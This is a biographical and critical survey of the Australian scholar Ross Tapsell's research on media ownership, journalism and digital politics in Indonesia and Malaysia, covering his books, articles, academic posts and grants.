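# Ross Tapsell: scholar of media and digital politics in Southeast Asia

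## How did Ross Tapsell come to study the media in Indonesia?

Ross Tapsell is an Australian researcher at the Australian National University (ANU) who studies media and politics in Southeast Asia, especially Indonesia. He is best known for *Media Power in Indonesia* (2017), a book about the country's media owners and the citizens who challenge them online, and for later work on disinformation, which is false or misleading material spread deliberately. He came to these subjects through history and journalism. In his first research, he studied what Australian reporters had told their readers about Indonesia and what had kept them from telling more.

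Tapsell took an honours degree in arts at Sydney and a doctorate at Wollongong, according to the Australian National University's *Ross Tapsell* profile page. His doctorate was in history, and Tampubolon (2015), in *Australians, reporting on Indonesia*, dates the research for it to 2005. The finished thesis, *A history of Australian journalism in Indonesia*, is dated 2009. Tapsell also worked in Indonesia for the English-language Jakarta Post and the Lombok Post. The biography that accompanies his talk *Digital Media Battlefields in Indonesia* gives no dates for either job, so it is unclear whether he worked in newspapers before he began his doctoral research. After the doctorate, he won an Endeavour Postdoctorate Award from the Australian government, which he held in 2010 as a visiting scholar at the University of Indonesia.

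### The New Order and the foreign press

President Suharto came to power in the upheaval of 1965-66 and ruled until 1998. His authoritarian government, the New Order, expected journalists to promote national development. The press was supposed to be "free but responsible", and the government decided what counted as responsible. Masduki (2022) recounts in *Same game new moves digital threats to journalists in Indonesia* that officials used direct censorship. A Ministry of Information also controlled the licences to publish. In 1994 Suharto banned Tempo, the country's leading news magazine.

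Reformasi, the movement for democratic reform, opened the press after Suharto fell. The 1999 Press Law guaranteed press freedom, and journalists began to criticise governments in print. They still ran risks. *Freedom of the Press 2010* rated Indonesia only "partly free", citing criminal defamation cases and a 2008 law that restricted expression online.

Australian correspondents had never worked the way the New Order thought journalists should, and Indonesians heard their reports too. Romano (2026), in *Strengthening bilateral relations through a new model for international study tours*, notes that Radio Australia's Indonesian-language service had an estimated 20 million regular listeners in Indonesia in the 1970s and 1980s and covered topics the domestic media did not. Six staff of Australian news organisations died during Indonesia's takeover of East Timor in 1975, five of them in the border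 town of Balibo. In 1980 the Indonesian government expelled the correspondent of the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, and then shut out the other Australians one by one. No Australian received a journalist's visa again for three years. Indonesia shut out Australian correspondents again in 1986, and they began to return on fixed postings only in 1989. Officials in both countries came to describe the Australian media as the main irritant between them, a complaint Tapsell found repeatedly in the documents he read for his thesis.

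### Missing a massacre

While still a doctoral student, Tapsell studied the gravest failure in that history, the reporting of the Indonesian killings of 1965 and 1966. The army, Muslim youth gangs and right-wing militias killed an estimated 500,000 members and supporters of the Indonesian communist party in the villages of Java, Bali and Sumatra. For *Australian reporting of the Indonesian killings of 1965-66* (2008), he examined what readers of one leading newspaper, The Sydney Morning Herald, could have learned at the time. He found the coverage "both limited and distorted". The newspaper treated the killings as background to two stories it considered more important, the change of leadership in Jakarta and the defeat of communism.

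Tapsell asked men who had reported from Jakarta why they missed the killings, which were only a short flight away, and published some of their answers the same year in a magazine piece, *Personality cults*. Philip Koch, the ABC's correspondent there from 1964 to 1967, said that going to Bali or Sumatra would have meant giving up the daily search for President Sukarno, Suharto's predecessor, and for whoever was really in control, which the ABC did not want. His successor, Mike Carlton, said he doubted that any journalist or diplomat in the capital knew the scale of the slaughter. The choice Koch described, to stay in Jakarta, would help to produce the lack of information Carlton described.

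Tapsell leans towards Koch. He argues that foreign desks reward reporters for using the highest-ranking source, so correspondents focus on the president, whoever holds the office. They kept doing this after losing access under Suharto, who waited seven years to give the foreign press a conference. In 1979, a few Australian journalists put on batik shirts and slipped into the Eid al-Fitr reception line at his home. Tapsell blames the same fixation for the thin Australian coverage of radical Islam in the 1980s and 1990s, because correspondents could not find that story among the Jakarta elite.

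Hamish McDonald, who reported from Jakarta in the late 1970s and later reviewed Tapsell's first book for the website New Mandala, adds two more causes. The military often blocked travel outside the capital in 1965-66, and the Australian government, which welcomed Suharto's rise, did not encourage editors to chase rumours of mass killing. So the palace habit was probably one cause among several, and the interviews don't show how much each mattered. The finding about the newspaper itself is more certain, because anyone can check what it printed. But it covers only one paper, and it is harder to establish how far that paper's coverage shaped what Australians later remembered of the killings.

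### East Timor and the decision to send troops

The press seems to have influenced events in 1999, unlike in 1965, when it reported too little to do so. East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia in August 1999, the Indonesian military and its militias responded with violence, and Australia led an international force, INTERFET, into the territory. *Australian reporting from East Timor 1975-1999* (Tapsell and Eidenfalk, 2013) traces how the work of Australian reporters there changed over those years. It draws on testimony from the journalists and 3,456 articles on East Timor that mainstream Australian newspapers published in 1998 and 1999. New rules on access had changed the job, and mobile equipment now let reporters send news home instantly. Tapsell and Eidenfalk conclude that these reports were "crucial in fostering" the Australian government's decision to send troops.

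Calling the reports crucial is a strong causal claim. It means that without them the government would have decided differently, or at least later, and the evidence supports only part of this. A collection of 3,456 articles shows that the papers covered East Timor heavily, and the articles' dates can show whether coverage grew before or after ministers acted. The journalists can describe what they saw, how they filed and what they hoped to achieve, but they were not present when the cabinet decided, and they have a natural interest in believing that their work mattered. Establishing the full claim would require cabinet papers, testimony from ministers and officials, and a way to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the events it reported.

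Other accounts give the press a smaller role. Crikey's *Howard and Kelly rewrite history on East Timor* (2009) argues that Prime Minister John Howard's government did not order preparations for a force until 7 September, more than a week after the ballot, and that the United States pushed Australia into leading it. The Strategist's *Remembering the lessons and legacies of Australia's East Timor intervention* stresses the role of the Indonesian president, B. J. Habibie, whose sudden offer of a referendum left officials in Canberra struggling to keep up. In an earlier book on the media and East Timor policy, Rodney Tiffen lists the media, public opinion and international disapproval as the three pressures that wore down Australia's position over a quarter of a century.

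News reports could still have fed the public anger and foreign disapproval that the other accounts emphasise. Tiffen's version, in which reporting worked slowly and alongside other forces, is safer than calling the reporting "crucial" because it needs less evidence.

### *By-lines, Balibo, Bali Bombings*

Tapsell reworked the thesis into his first book, *By-Lines, Balibo, Bali Bombings*. Reviewers date it to 2014, while the publisher lists its release as 15 January 2015. The book covers the end of the Second World War to the present and draws on interviews with Australian and Indonesian journalists and officials. The earliest memories come from Tony Rafty, a cartoonist who arrived in Jakarta in 1945, knocked on the palace door and asked for Sukarno. He was soon drawing Sukarno and his first cabinet, and the two men stayed friends.

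Tapsell places the turn from such ease to hostility at Balibo, the subject of a chapter he had published in 2011 as *Battlefield Balibo*. Five television newsmen from Australia died there on 16 October 1975 as Indonesian troops advanced into East Timor. In 2007 a coronial inquest in New South Wales found that the men had identified themselves as Australians and that the soldiers then killed them (APSN 2009). Indonesia maintains that they died in crossfire. Tapsell treats the deaths as a lasting cause of mistrust on both sides. In his account, many Australian journalists saw them as a reason to expose what their own government had covered up, while Indonesian officials believed the Australian press was pursuing a vendetta.

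The corruption story of 1986 confirmed that belief. David Jenkins, a journalist until then known as a friend of Indonesia, wrote a front-page article for The Sydney Morning Herald on the business dealings of Suharto and his family. Tampubolon recalls Jenkins's nickname for the president's wife, "Madame Tien Percent", after the commission she supposedly took on every project. The government barred Australian journalists from entering Indonesia and let the visas of the two Australian correspondents in Jakarta lapse. When President Reagan came to Bali that spring to meet Southeast Asian leaders, Indonesia expelled two ABC journalists who had come to cover the visit, apparently in retaliation, along with a New York Times correspondent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brutishness in Bali*. In Canberra, Liberal senator Baden Teague blamed the newspaper. Tapsell played the episode down when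 he launched the book in Jakarta. He told Tampubolon that threats, violence and restrictions were routine under the New Order, particularly in outlying regions such as Papua and Timor.

Tapsell also blames Australian officials. He argues that by the 1990s they distrusted the press enough to borrow some of the Indonesian government's methods for steering coverage. The book also covers the Indonesian translators, fixers and camera operators whom most histories of foreign reporting leave out. Duncan Graham, who reviewed it in *Can we ever be mates* (2015), notes that officials pressed these workers to restrain their Australian employers, who could fly home when trouble came.

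The book ends with Tapsell seeing "greater sensationalism, distortion and spectacle" in the reporting of Australia's neighbours, even though censors have mostly gone. He attributes this to shifts of power that McDonald describes as economic and technological. Budgets shrank while the news cycle became continuous. Cheap flights and satellite phones let editors send someone in for a big story, typically an Australian on trial for drugs in Bali, instead of keeping a specialist in the country. The remaining correspondents could do much of the job from a desk.

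This is a persuasive account of how the work changed, but Tapsell's own earlier findings make it harder to read as a story of decline. The resident correspondents of the 1960s had daily access to the president, yet they missed one of the largest massacres of the century. Present-day coverage may be more lurid, but that does not mean Australians once knew more.

McDonald accepts Tapsell's picture of parachute journalism but disputes the importance he gives to Balibo. He argues that Australian disillusionment began earlier, with Indonesia's Confrontation campaign in the 1960s, the manipulated vote that secured its hold on Papua in 1969, and the crackdown on liberal critics in 1974. He also denies that hostility to Indonesia drove the investigation of the killings, since much of the work was done by Jenkins and himself, two reporters whom others thought too forgiving of Suharto. McDonald has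 a stake in the argument, having co-written a book on Balibo, but his chronology is hard to dismiss. Graham complains instead that Tapsell should have updated the thesis. He objects to the omission of Michael Bachelard, who had recently reported at length from West Papua and elsewhere outside the capital, and whose work McDonald also cites as an exception to the trend.

### Inside Indonesian newsrooms

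By 2010 Tapsell had begun asking Indonesian journalists what stopped them from reporting what they saw, a question he had already put to Australians. He found an answer in the case of the Surabaya Post. In 2006 mud began to erupt at Sidoarjo, near the city of Surabaya, where the company Lapindo Brantas was drilling for gas. The mud displaced more than 40,000 people. The family business of Aburizal Bakrie, then a government minister, controlled Lapindo. In 2008 Bakrie bought the struggling newspaper, and two Lapindo executives became its directors.

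Journalists at the paper told Tapsell what followed, as he reported in *Stopping the flow* (Inside Indonesia, 2010). Editors were told to write "Sidoarjo mudflow" instead of the usual name, which included "Lapindo". Reporters felt constant pressure to quote company sources, and human interest stories about the victims dwindled. Some said that superiors had told them not to write badly of Lapindo, while others avoided it without being told because they feared for their jobs. The chief editor, Dhimam Abror, denied any direct intervention by Bakrie and said that his staff simply had better access to the company's side. Criticism of the company was also harder to defend because police had dropped their investigation and a government inquiry had declared the mudflow a natural disaster.

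Testimony is stronger evidence here than in the East Timor study, because these journalists were describing instructions and fears in their own newsroom. Even the chief editor conceded that he and his colleagues knew it was better to write some stories from another angle. In *Politics and the Press in Indonesia* (2012), Tapsell concluded that the purchase had led to a "dramatic decline" in the journalists' autonomy to cover matters relating to their owner.

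He widened the argument in *Old Tricks in a New Era* (2012), based on interviews at several newspapers. Under the New Order, journalists had learned to censor themselves out of fear of the government. He argued that the habit survived Reformasi because owners had replaced the government as the main source of pressure. Scholars have cited this paper far more than his work on Australian reporting. ANU lists 62 Scopus citations for it and 6 for the article on the 1965-66 killings. In *Fear and favour* (2014), he listed the penalties that journalists feared if they crossed an owner, including a reprimand, a transfer to the night desk and, in extreme cases, dismissal.

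In *The Media and Subnational Authoritarianism in Papua* (2015), Tapsell found that security forces and local government, rather than media owners, were still the main influences on mainstream news in Papua, and that local reporters lacked freedoms their colleagues had elsewhere in Indonesia.

From January 2015, Tapsell spent time in Indonesia's main newsrooms for a larger research project. Two Australian drug traffickers, Andrew Chan and Myuran Sukumaran, were facing execution at the time, and he reported that very few newsroom staff were critical of the government's hard line. Executives at Kompas, the most widely circulated newspaper, were an exception and lobbied the government to hold off. Elsewhere he found only mild interest in the condemned prisoners, including the Indonesians. He thought much of the coverage followed whatever would stir emotion, and many Indonesians supported the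 death penalty. He did not attribute the lack of interest to orders from owners or officials.

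## What posts has he held, and what is his role now?

Tapsell was a lecturer in Asian Studies at ANU when he launched his first book. Tampubolon described him by that title in February 2015, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs (2016) still did in April 2016. He is in the School of Culture, History and Language, part of the university's College of Asia and the Pacific.

The biographies attached to his articles and talks date his promotions only roughly. The earliest firm date for "senior lecturer" is 26 February 2022, in an article for the website East Asia Forum, but he probably reached that rank several years earlier. An undated biography in La Vie des idées, a French online magazine, also gives him that title. It lists two of his books from 2017 but not the collection he co-edited in 2020, which suggests that he was promoted between 2016 and 2020.

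He was still a senior lecturer at the Australian National University in January 2023. He was an associate professor by 30 July 2025, when the Lowy Institute (2025), a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, hosted him on a panel about Malaysia. In a December 2024 interview, CSOH (2024), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, introduced him as a "researcher and lecturer", but this may describe his work rather than his rank, so it doesn't help much in dating the change.

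The Australian National University (ANU) gave him different titles on its web pages in 2026. In May, its research portal listed him as an associate professor registered to supervise research students, while the ANU Malaysia Institute's staff page listed him as a "Researcher". His ANU profile also used "Researcher" in August, and still places him in the School of Culture, History and Language.

The shorter title could mean that his contract changed, since the staff page lists academic ranks for most of his ANU colleagues. But it could also be a loose description, like the one CSOH used before any of these pages appeared. He is therefore best described as a researcher at ANU whose last confirmed rank is associate professor.

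### The Malaysia Institute

Tapsell's longest-running administrative job was directing the ANU Malaysia Institute. His early publications were mostly about Indonesia, but by April 2016 his biography also listed Malaysian media as a research area. The institute opened on 30 November that year with Tapsell as its first director. According to Malay Mail (2016), it brought together about 40 academics and graduate students already working on Malaysian topics, making it the largest academic institution devoted to the country outside Malaysia.

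ANU had announced a similar plan in November 2014, when it signed an agreement with the National University of Malaysia to set up a research base in Canberra. Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Muhyiddin Yassin, attended the ceremony and called the plan "a game changer", according to Research Professional News' *Malaysian studies institute launched at ANU* (2014). It is unclear whether the 2016 institute grew out of that agreement.

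Tapsell justified the new institute partly by Malaysia's importance to Australia. He told Malay Mail that Malaysia was Australia's second-largest trading partner in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and eighth-largest overall, and he pointed to recent agreements on crime and terrorism. His other reason was that Australians were losing their knowledge of the country. He said ANU scholars had written many of the most respected works on Malaysian history, politics and law, but Australian scholarship on Malaysia had declined in recent years, and more Australians had studied Malay in the 1970s than did in 2016.

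He gave no figures for any of this, at least in the newspaper, and not everyone in the field described the problem as he did. Three months before the launch, the Asian Studies Association of Australia (ASAA) published *Time for leadership and engagement in Malaysian Studies in Australia* (2016), which calls for new leadership in the field but also describes "a rich tradition" and excellent work across many disciplines, from anthropology to law. In this account, the problem was that scholars worked quietly and had no functioning national structure to connect them. Universities were also nervous about offending the Malaysian government, then caught up in the scandal over 1MDB, a state investment fund. The article urged scholars to spend less effort predicting when Prime Minister Najib Razak would fall and more on working with Malaysian colleagues as partners.

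The two accounts are compatible, since good work can continue while fewer students take it up, but they call for different remedies. An institute can connect scattered researchers fairly cheaply, but it can't by itself revive the teaching of Malay in schools and universities, the loss Tapsell stressed. When the Malaysian radio station BFM 89.9 interviewed him in May 2017 for *Wither Australia's Education Brand?* (2017), it again started from the decline of language study.

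The ANU Malaysia Institute describes itself as an "academic hub" and an open network, with research partnerships and teaching at ANU and activities across Australia. Its main public event is the Malaysia Update, a conference held every two years in Canberra. *ANU Malaysia Update 2025*, the institute's programme for that year's conference, lists sessions on foreign policy, culture and politics under the theme of Malaysia's role in its region. Tapsell gave opening remarks alongside the Malaysian high commissioner and an Australian member of parliament, then moderated the political session, where Syaza Farhana Shukri of the International Islamic University Malaysia was the main speaker. The day ended with a roundtable on the state of Malaysian studies, where seven scholars gave short presentations on fields ranging from ancient history to political economy.

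At the Lowy Institute event in July 2025, Tapsell discussed Malaysia's year as chair of ASEAN with Syaza and Ngeow Chow Bing, who directs the Institute of China Studies at the University of Malaya. They focused on how Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's government would handle a trade war and the rivalry between the United States and China. Tapsell was probably invited because of his directorship, since a scholar of newspapers and social media would not normally sit on such a panel.

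He was still director on 26 September 2025, when the institute posted a message from him in that role. By 30 April 2026 the director was Ying Xin Show, who is given that title in the institute's report of a visit by Tengku Maimun Tuan Mat, Malaysia's first female chief justice. The institute's news list, *All news*, has no announcement of the handover, so the exact date and the reason remain unknown. If Tapsell served without a break, he was director for almost nine years.

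Show, who succeeded Tapsell as director of the ANU Malaysia Institute, had already moderated the cultural session at its 2025 conference and spoken at the conference's roundtable. The ANU Korea Institute's profile page, *Ying Xin Show*, describes her as a senior lecturer who studies migration, decolonisation and the Cold War through literature and the arts. She has also translated the Singapore writer Alfian Sa'at into Chinese. Tapsell remained involved with the Malaysia Institute, and in May 2026 its staff page listed him among the nine members of its advisory board.

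### Australia's knowledge of its neighbours

The decline Tapsell described in 2016 became a larger complaint during the Covid-19 pandemic. His first book had ended with Australian newspapers and broadcasters sending fewer specialists to Asia. To measure the coverage Australians were getting instead, he recorded stories about the pandemic abroad on the ABC's 7 p.m. news, its current affairs programme 7.30 and other major outlets for a peer-reviewed article, *The Australian media's foreign news coverage of COVID-19 and its declining reportage* (2021).

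Tapsell examined foreign Covid coverage from 1 December 2020 to 28 February 2021 in a shorter piece from 2022, *Australia's Anglo-focussed Covid news coverage*. He found that 53 per cent of this coverage was about the United States and the United Kingdom, 5 per cent was about Southeast Asia and 1.5 per cent was about South Asia.

He attributes part of the imbalance to budget cuts. In 2014 the government cut the ABC's ten-year, A$223 million funding for its international television service. That year the ABC also scaled back its foreign bureaus, sold its Bangkok office and dropped the programme Asia Pacific Focus. Tapsell cites an estimate by the journalist Graeme Dobell that the ABC's annual spending on international broadcasting fell from A$36 million in 2010 to about A$11 million in 2018. Newspapers economised too. The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age merged their Indonesia and Southeast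 Asia posts in 2018, and The Australian expected its Jakarta correspondent to cover South Asia as well. When infections in India reached record levels in 2021, Australian outlets relied heavily on one ABC reporter in Delhi, James Oaten.

Tapsell thinks budgets are only part of the explanation. Australian newspapers rarely used even the Reuters and Agence France-Presse stories from these countries, which would have cost far less than a bureau. They also made little use of Asian journalists who write in English, while the ABC often interviewed American politicians and analysts. He argues that editors found disaster in rich, English-speaking countries more shocking and therefore more newsworthy. He cites 7.30, which in January 2021 described the virus in Britain as spreading on a scale "difficult to comprehend". He points out that it was also spreading through Indonesia, the Philippines, India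 and South Africa.

The point about news agencies is his best evidence, because it distinguishes a lack of interest from a lack of funds. The percentages are harder to interpret. His three months coincided with a terrible winter in Britain and the United States and ended before the largest outbreaks of 2021 in India and Indonesia, so some of the imbalance reflected where people were dying. A fairer test would compare each country's share of coverage with its share of deaths over a longer period. A single three-month sample also cannot show a decline. Tapsell relies instead on the closed bureaus and merged posts, which do show that Australian outlets had fewer reporters in the region.

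He returned to the subject in *Australia's mainstream media neglected Asia's Covid stories*, published by the Lowy Institute on 5 January 2023, which challenged the belief that audiences care only about countries with cultural or ethnic ties to their own. Before the pandemic, well over a million Australians a year took holidays in Bali, about 800,000 went to Thailand and 350,000 to Malaysia. Roughly 10,000 were reportedly living in Bali in 2020. These numbers show that many Australians have some connection with the region, but they are weaker evidence that Australians want more news about it than they get, since people who holiday in Bali may not want to read about Indonesian health policy. Tapsell also cites earlier research that supports him more directly, which found that editors don't always give audiences what they want.

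The 2023 article connects his argument about the media to the one he made when the institute opened. He writes that Indonesian language programmes boomed in the 1970s and 1980s, then declined rapidly from the early 2000s and further in the decade before the article. The number of Australian university programmes in Hindi fell from six to one. Thousands of students enrol in international relations each year, but few of them study an Asian language. In Tapsell's view, Australians in both lecture halls and newsrooms take an "international" outlook to mean an English-speaking one. He looks to a new generation in newsrooms to change this, although his account of shrinking budgets suggests that they would also need more money.

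### Fellowships, New Mandala and a journal

Tapsell has been both a visiting fellow and an associate fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore that has also published some of his work. His 2026 biography at the Australian National University (ANU) lists the visiting fellowship, normally a temporary position, as a former role. An undated note from UBC Press, a Canadian publisher that carries ISEAS titles, describes him as a senior lecturer at ANU and an associate fellow at ISEAS, which is usually a looser affiliation. The note predates his promotion to associate professor, so he may no longer hold the associate fellowship.

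Besides his 2010 stay at the University of Indonesia, he has been a visiting fellow at Indiana University in Bloomington and at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales, a graduate school of social science in Paris. The biographies give no dates for the American and French visits. He sits on the editorial board of *Asiascape: Digital Asia*, an international scholarly journal published by Brill.

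His link with New Mandala, a site that publishes news and analysis of Southeast Asia by academics, is less formal. New Mandala lists him as an author and La Vie des idées describes him as "involved in" the site, but neither calls him an editor. He was probably contributing by 14 August 2014, the date of an image the site credits to him.

At ANU, he takes part in the Philippines Institute and belongs to the academic networks of the Indonesia Project and the Indonesia Institute. Some of this work is also listed among his grants.

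### Grants

The university's portal lists five projects running in 2025 or later. Tapsell led one and was a co-investigator on the others.

| Project | Tapsell's role | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countering an infodemic in Southeast Asia | Principal investigator | 30 October 2023 | 31 May 2026 |
| Philippines Project | Co-investigator | 1 August 2023 | 31 December 2027 |
| Indonesia Project Phase V | Co-investigator | 31 October 2022 | 31 December 2026 |
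| Knowledge Sector Initiative, Phase 2 | Co-investigator | 9 July 2018 | 31 December 2027 |
| Coercive Control | Co-investigator | 1 January 2022 | 8 May 2025 |

The project he led, on how technology companies could be held accountable for an infodemic, is the closest to his own research. An infodemic is a flood of information, much of it false, that makes reliable advice hard to find. His part in the other projects is harder to judge. He is one of 18 co-investigators on the Indonesia Project grant and one of two on the Knowledge Sector Initiative, an Australian-Indonesian programme to bring more research into policymaking. The project on coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships, is well outside his usual subjects, and the portal does not specify what he contributed.

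## What do his books on digital media argue?

Tapsell had learned from reporters in Surabaya what an owner could do to one newspaper. In *Media Power in Indonesia* (2017), he asks what owners can do when digital technology lets them run newspapers, television stations and websites as a single business, and how citizens can use the same technology against them. He describes a "digital media paradox" in which print, television and online media are merging while Indonesian society is growing more divided, because the technology strengthens both the owners and their critics, who want to take the country in different directions.

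The book draws on seven years of interviews in Jakarta and several provincial media centres, according to Antje Missbach's *Book Review* (2017). Tapsell interviewed media owners and their staff, and also used what he saw in the newsrooms. As in the East Timor study, interviews with insiders reveal more about how the media work than about the effects of their coverage. This limitation matters for his discussion of the 2014 presidential election.

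### How the owners grew

Tapsell begins with history, drawing on the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that the form of a medium matters more than its content. He argues that each new medium in Indonesia favoured a particular group. Nationalist newspapers helped a small, literate elite imagine a nation. Television suited the New Order because broadcasting needed capital and central control. Indonesia had 212,580 registered sets in 1971 and nearly three million by 1983, when state television reached an estimated 95.5 million people.

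Tapsell thinks technology gives some people more power to act but doesn't cause political change by itself. The newspapers are an important precedent because they mattered even though few people could read them. Official figures for internet access were low when he wrote, so he needed a reason to think that a connected minority could change national politics. The precedent shows that this was possible, but the evidence for it has to come from the digital era.

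After Suharto fell, businessmen such as Surya Paloh and Hary Tanoesoedibjo bought media companies and television channels that his family had owned. By 2017 eight groups dominated the industry. Tapsell calls them digital conglomerates, companies that own television, print and online outlets. When text, sound and pictures are digital, a company can share staff and material among its outlets, so the groups with the most outlets save the most money. In a related chapter, *The political economy of digital media* (2018), Tapsell writes that smaller news sites struggled and some were dying out. The large groups meanwhile moved into online shopping, games, travel and job advertisements, building what he calls digital "ecosystems".

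Tapsell found much less variety in the news than the number of owners, eight, might suggest. The groups produced their news centrally, which kept the focus on Jakarta, and regional outlets often made too little money to stay relevant. Islamic media never found a form of advertising that was both profitable and religiously acceptable. Commercial outlets added religious themes to meet demand, but Missbach notes that this often turned religion into a product and drove more radical believers to less controlled parts of the web.

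*The Media Landscape in Indonesia*, a later study on the ISEAS institute's commentary site, Fulcrum, supports the main finding, concluding that digital media have not made ownership or editorial content more diverse. But it stresses that running a media company is expensive, so many new outlets depend on a conglomerate's money. If that is right, the owners' existing wealth may explain more of the concentration than the technology does.

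### Jokowi, Prabowo and the owners

The book's main test of these ideas is the rise of Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi. He came from outside the New Order elite and became mayor of Solo in 2005, governor of Jakarta in 2012 and president in 2014. His opponent in 2014, Prabowo Subianto, was a former army general who had founded his own party, Gerindra. Prabowo succeeded him as president in 2024, with Jokowi's support.

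Several news owners in 2014 were media oligarchs, very wealthy men who also held or sought political power. Some had used their stations to promote themselves for president, but voters showed little interest, and these owners then became kingmakers. Aburizal Bakrie, who owned the news channel TVOne, and Hary Tanoesoedibjo backed Prabowo, while Paloh, who owned its rival MetroTV, backed Jokowi. Tapsell calls this a "multi-oligarchy" because each owner pursued his own interests rather than acting as part of a cartel. On election night, TVOne declared Prabowo the winner and MetroTV declared Jokowi the winner.

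In *Oligarch puppet or people's choice?*, an essay written in October 2014, Tapsell gave two explanations of Jokowi's victory. The first is that one set of oligarchs beat another. Prabowo and Megawati Sukarnoputri, a former president who led the party PDI-P, had made it possible for Jokowi to run for governor. Prabowo and his millionaire brother paid for television advertising. TVOne and MetroTV then made Jokowi a national figure by constantly covering his *blusukan*, or impromptu visits.

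Tapsell prefers the second explanation, that Jokowi's victory broke with the old elite. Jokowi still had to beat a well-funded incumbent in Jakarta, and neither Prabowo nor Megawati had nominated him to make him president, since both wanted the job. Media owners kept running stories about him because audiences wanted them and dropping him would have cost money. Prabowo's presidential campaign was professional, while Jokowi's was often chaotic, and Tapsell believes volunteers largely saved it. He developed the argument in the article *Indonesia's media oligarchy and the "Jokowi phenomenon"*. ANU lists 69 Scopus citations for it, slightly more than for *Old Tricks in a New Era*.

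The coverage of 2012 and 2013 is his best evidence. Stations whose owners had presidential ambitions built up a rival, Jokowi, which suggests that commercial pressure could override an owner's political interests. But it doesn't show that volunteers decided the election. Tapsell calls the result close, so Jokowi might have lost without his volunteers or without MetroTV. Missbach notes that in Tapsell's account the volunteers were not enough and Jokowi also needed some of the oligarchs' media, whose owners would then want a share of power.

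Early in Jokowi's presidency, Tapsell wrote in New Mandala's *The empire strikes back* that the oligarchs had so far largely beaten the digital campaigners. A plan to let the public help choose the cabinet online failed, and Megawati, Paloh and Vice-President Jusuf Kalla had far more influence over the appointments. Activists used Twitter to defend the anti-corruption commission in its conflict with the police, but Jokowi still made Megawati's favourite, Budi Gunawan, deputy police chief.

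Later writers have been harsher. *How Indonesia's cyberspace entrenches oligarchic power*, a 2024 commentary in The Jakarta Post, attributes the rise of both Jokowi and Prabowo to oligarchs who extended their power online. Perry World House's *The Media in Indonesia* traces the country's democratic decline to Jokowi's administration, which it accuses of repressing dissent and narrowing electoral competition. This record counts against the hopes many Indonesians had for Jokowi in 2014, but it is less damaging to Tapsell's account of Jokowi's victory, because a politician can take office as an outsider and then make deals with the elite.

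### Ahok and the limits of citizen media

Jokowi's running mate in Jakarta in 2012 was Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, known as Ahok. Tapsell calls him an anomaly in Indonesian politics. He was an ethnic Chinese Christian in a mostly Muslim country, and he came from Sumatra, while most leading politicians came from Java. He also swore in public and lost his temper. Both men had made their names in local government after reforms let voters elect mayors and regents directly. They were clear underdogs in Jakarta, and Tapsell credits their victory partly to young city dwellers who campaigned for them online.

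Ahok is a weaker example of citizen power than Jokowi. He became governor because Jokowi left for the presidency, so Jakarta's voters had elected him only as deputy governor. In 2017 they decisively voted him out. Tim Lindsey, writing for ASAA's *Indonesian politics* pages, called the defeat a triumph for hardline Islamist agitators after years of pressure from the Muslim right.

Tapsell does not assume that popular movements will be liberal. He writes that participatory media "are not always emancipatory and reformist", and he worries about the spread of short, clickable news. His clearest example of success is Kawal Pemilu ("Guard the Elections"), a volunteer project that collected and added up polling-station results from around the country in 2014. When the two news channels declared different winners, citizens could use it to check the count themselves.

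Most citizen media achieved less. Tapsell found that people without journalistic training usually offered opinions instead of original reporting. They often had to go through established outlets to reach a large audience, and the owners of those outlets could censor them. The state did little to regulate the conglomerates but prosecuted ordinary critics, some for complaining online about traffic or hospitals. Digital technology strengthened both owners and citizens, but the owners had money and legal safety that the citizens lacked.

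### What the reviewers thought

Missbach, an anthropologist at Monash University, raises no serious objection. She calls the book "sobering" and praises Tapsell for avoiding the easy enthusiasm of other writers on social media. In a 2020 review in the journal Archipel, *Ross Tapsell, Media power in Indonesia*, Edwin Jurriëns also admires the interviews, readable style and attention to contradictions on both sides. Jurriëns had edited a book with Tapsell in 2017, so his praise carries less weight than Missbach's.

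His criticisms are more useful. He notes that Tapsell gives citizens' resistance only one chapter and one major case, Kawal Pemilu, while covering the companies in detail. He also thinks Tapsell defines politics too narrowly, as elections and the media business, and neglects class, gender and ethnicity and how people explore them through art and entertainment. Tapsell's account of owners and volunteers helps explain how Ahok reached office, but religion and ethnicity were central to his defeat, which lends some support to the second criticism.

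### What Tapsell thinks of the owners now

Tapsell restated his thesis in *Media Ownership in the Digital Era* (2019), writing that "digitalisation enables big media to become bigger". But the same essay complicates this thesis with the case of the Philippines, where media owners also had large business empires and President Rodrigo Duterte used those businesses against them. His government pursued the owners of the newspaper The Inquirer over taxes connected with their Dunkin' Donuts business, and closed the resort island of Boracay, where the owners of the broadcaster MBC had hotels. Tapsell and his colleague Clarissa David found many owners and executives afraid to speak on the record, and one played music on her phone during the interview in case the government was listening.

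Owning other businesses made the Indonesian conglomerates stronger but left the Philippine owners open to threats from the president. The size of a media group is therefore a poor guide to its owner's political power, which also depends on whether the president wants the owner as an ally and how far he is willing to use the state against him.

In 2019 Tapsell described the established media industry as a "dominant paradigm" through which elites held power. By December 2024 he had changed his view, telling Arshi Qureshi in an interview for CSOH that traditional media was no longer the dominant force it had been. He said politicians and wealthy elites now also paid influencers, or spoke to citizens directly on platforms where no journalist could question them.

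He still considered concentrated ownership harmful. Conglomerates had bought independent news sites and contributed to the decline of local news by centralizing their operations in capital cities. Their outlets covered politicians and celebrities in the capital but gave little coverage to the hold that elites and security forces had on regional economies.

### *Digital Indonesia*

*Digital Indonesia: Connectivity and Divergence* (2017), which Tapsell edited with Jurriëns, grew out of ANU's Indonesia Update conference of September 2016. Its 15 chapters cover subjects from government to art. The subtitle recalls the paradox of *Media Power in Indonesia*, but "divergence" here also covers unequal access to the internet and the state's treatment of people who use it, as well as the contest between owners and citizens.

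The editors report in their introduction, *Challenges and opportunities of the digital 'revolution' in Indonesia*, that the country had 76 million Facebook users in 2016 but an internet penetration rate of only about 25 per cent. About four-fifths of internet users lived on Java and Sumatra. An estimated 97 per cent of people in Jakarta owned a mobile phone, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of Papuans. These figures are uncertain because many Indonesians say in surveys that they use Facebook but don't have internet access.

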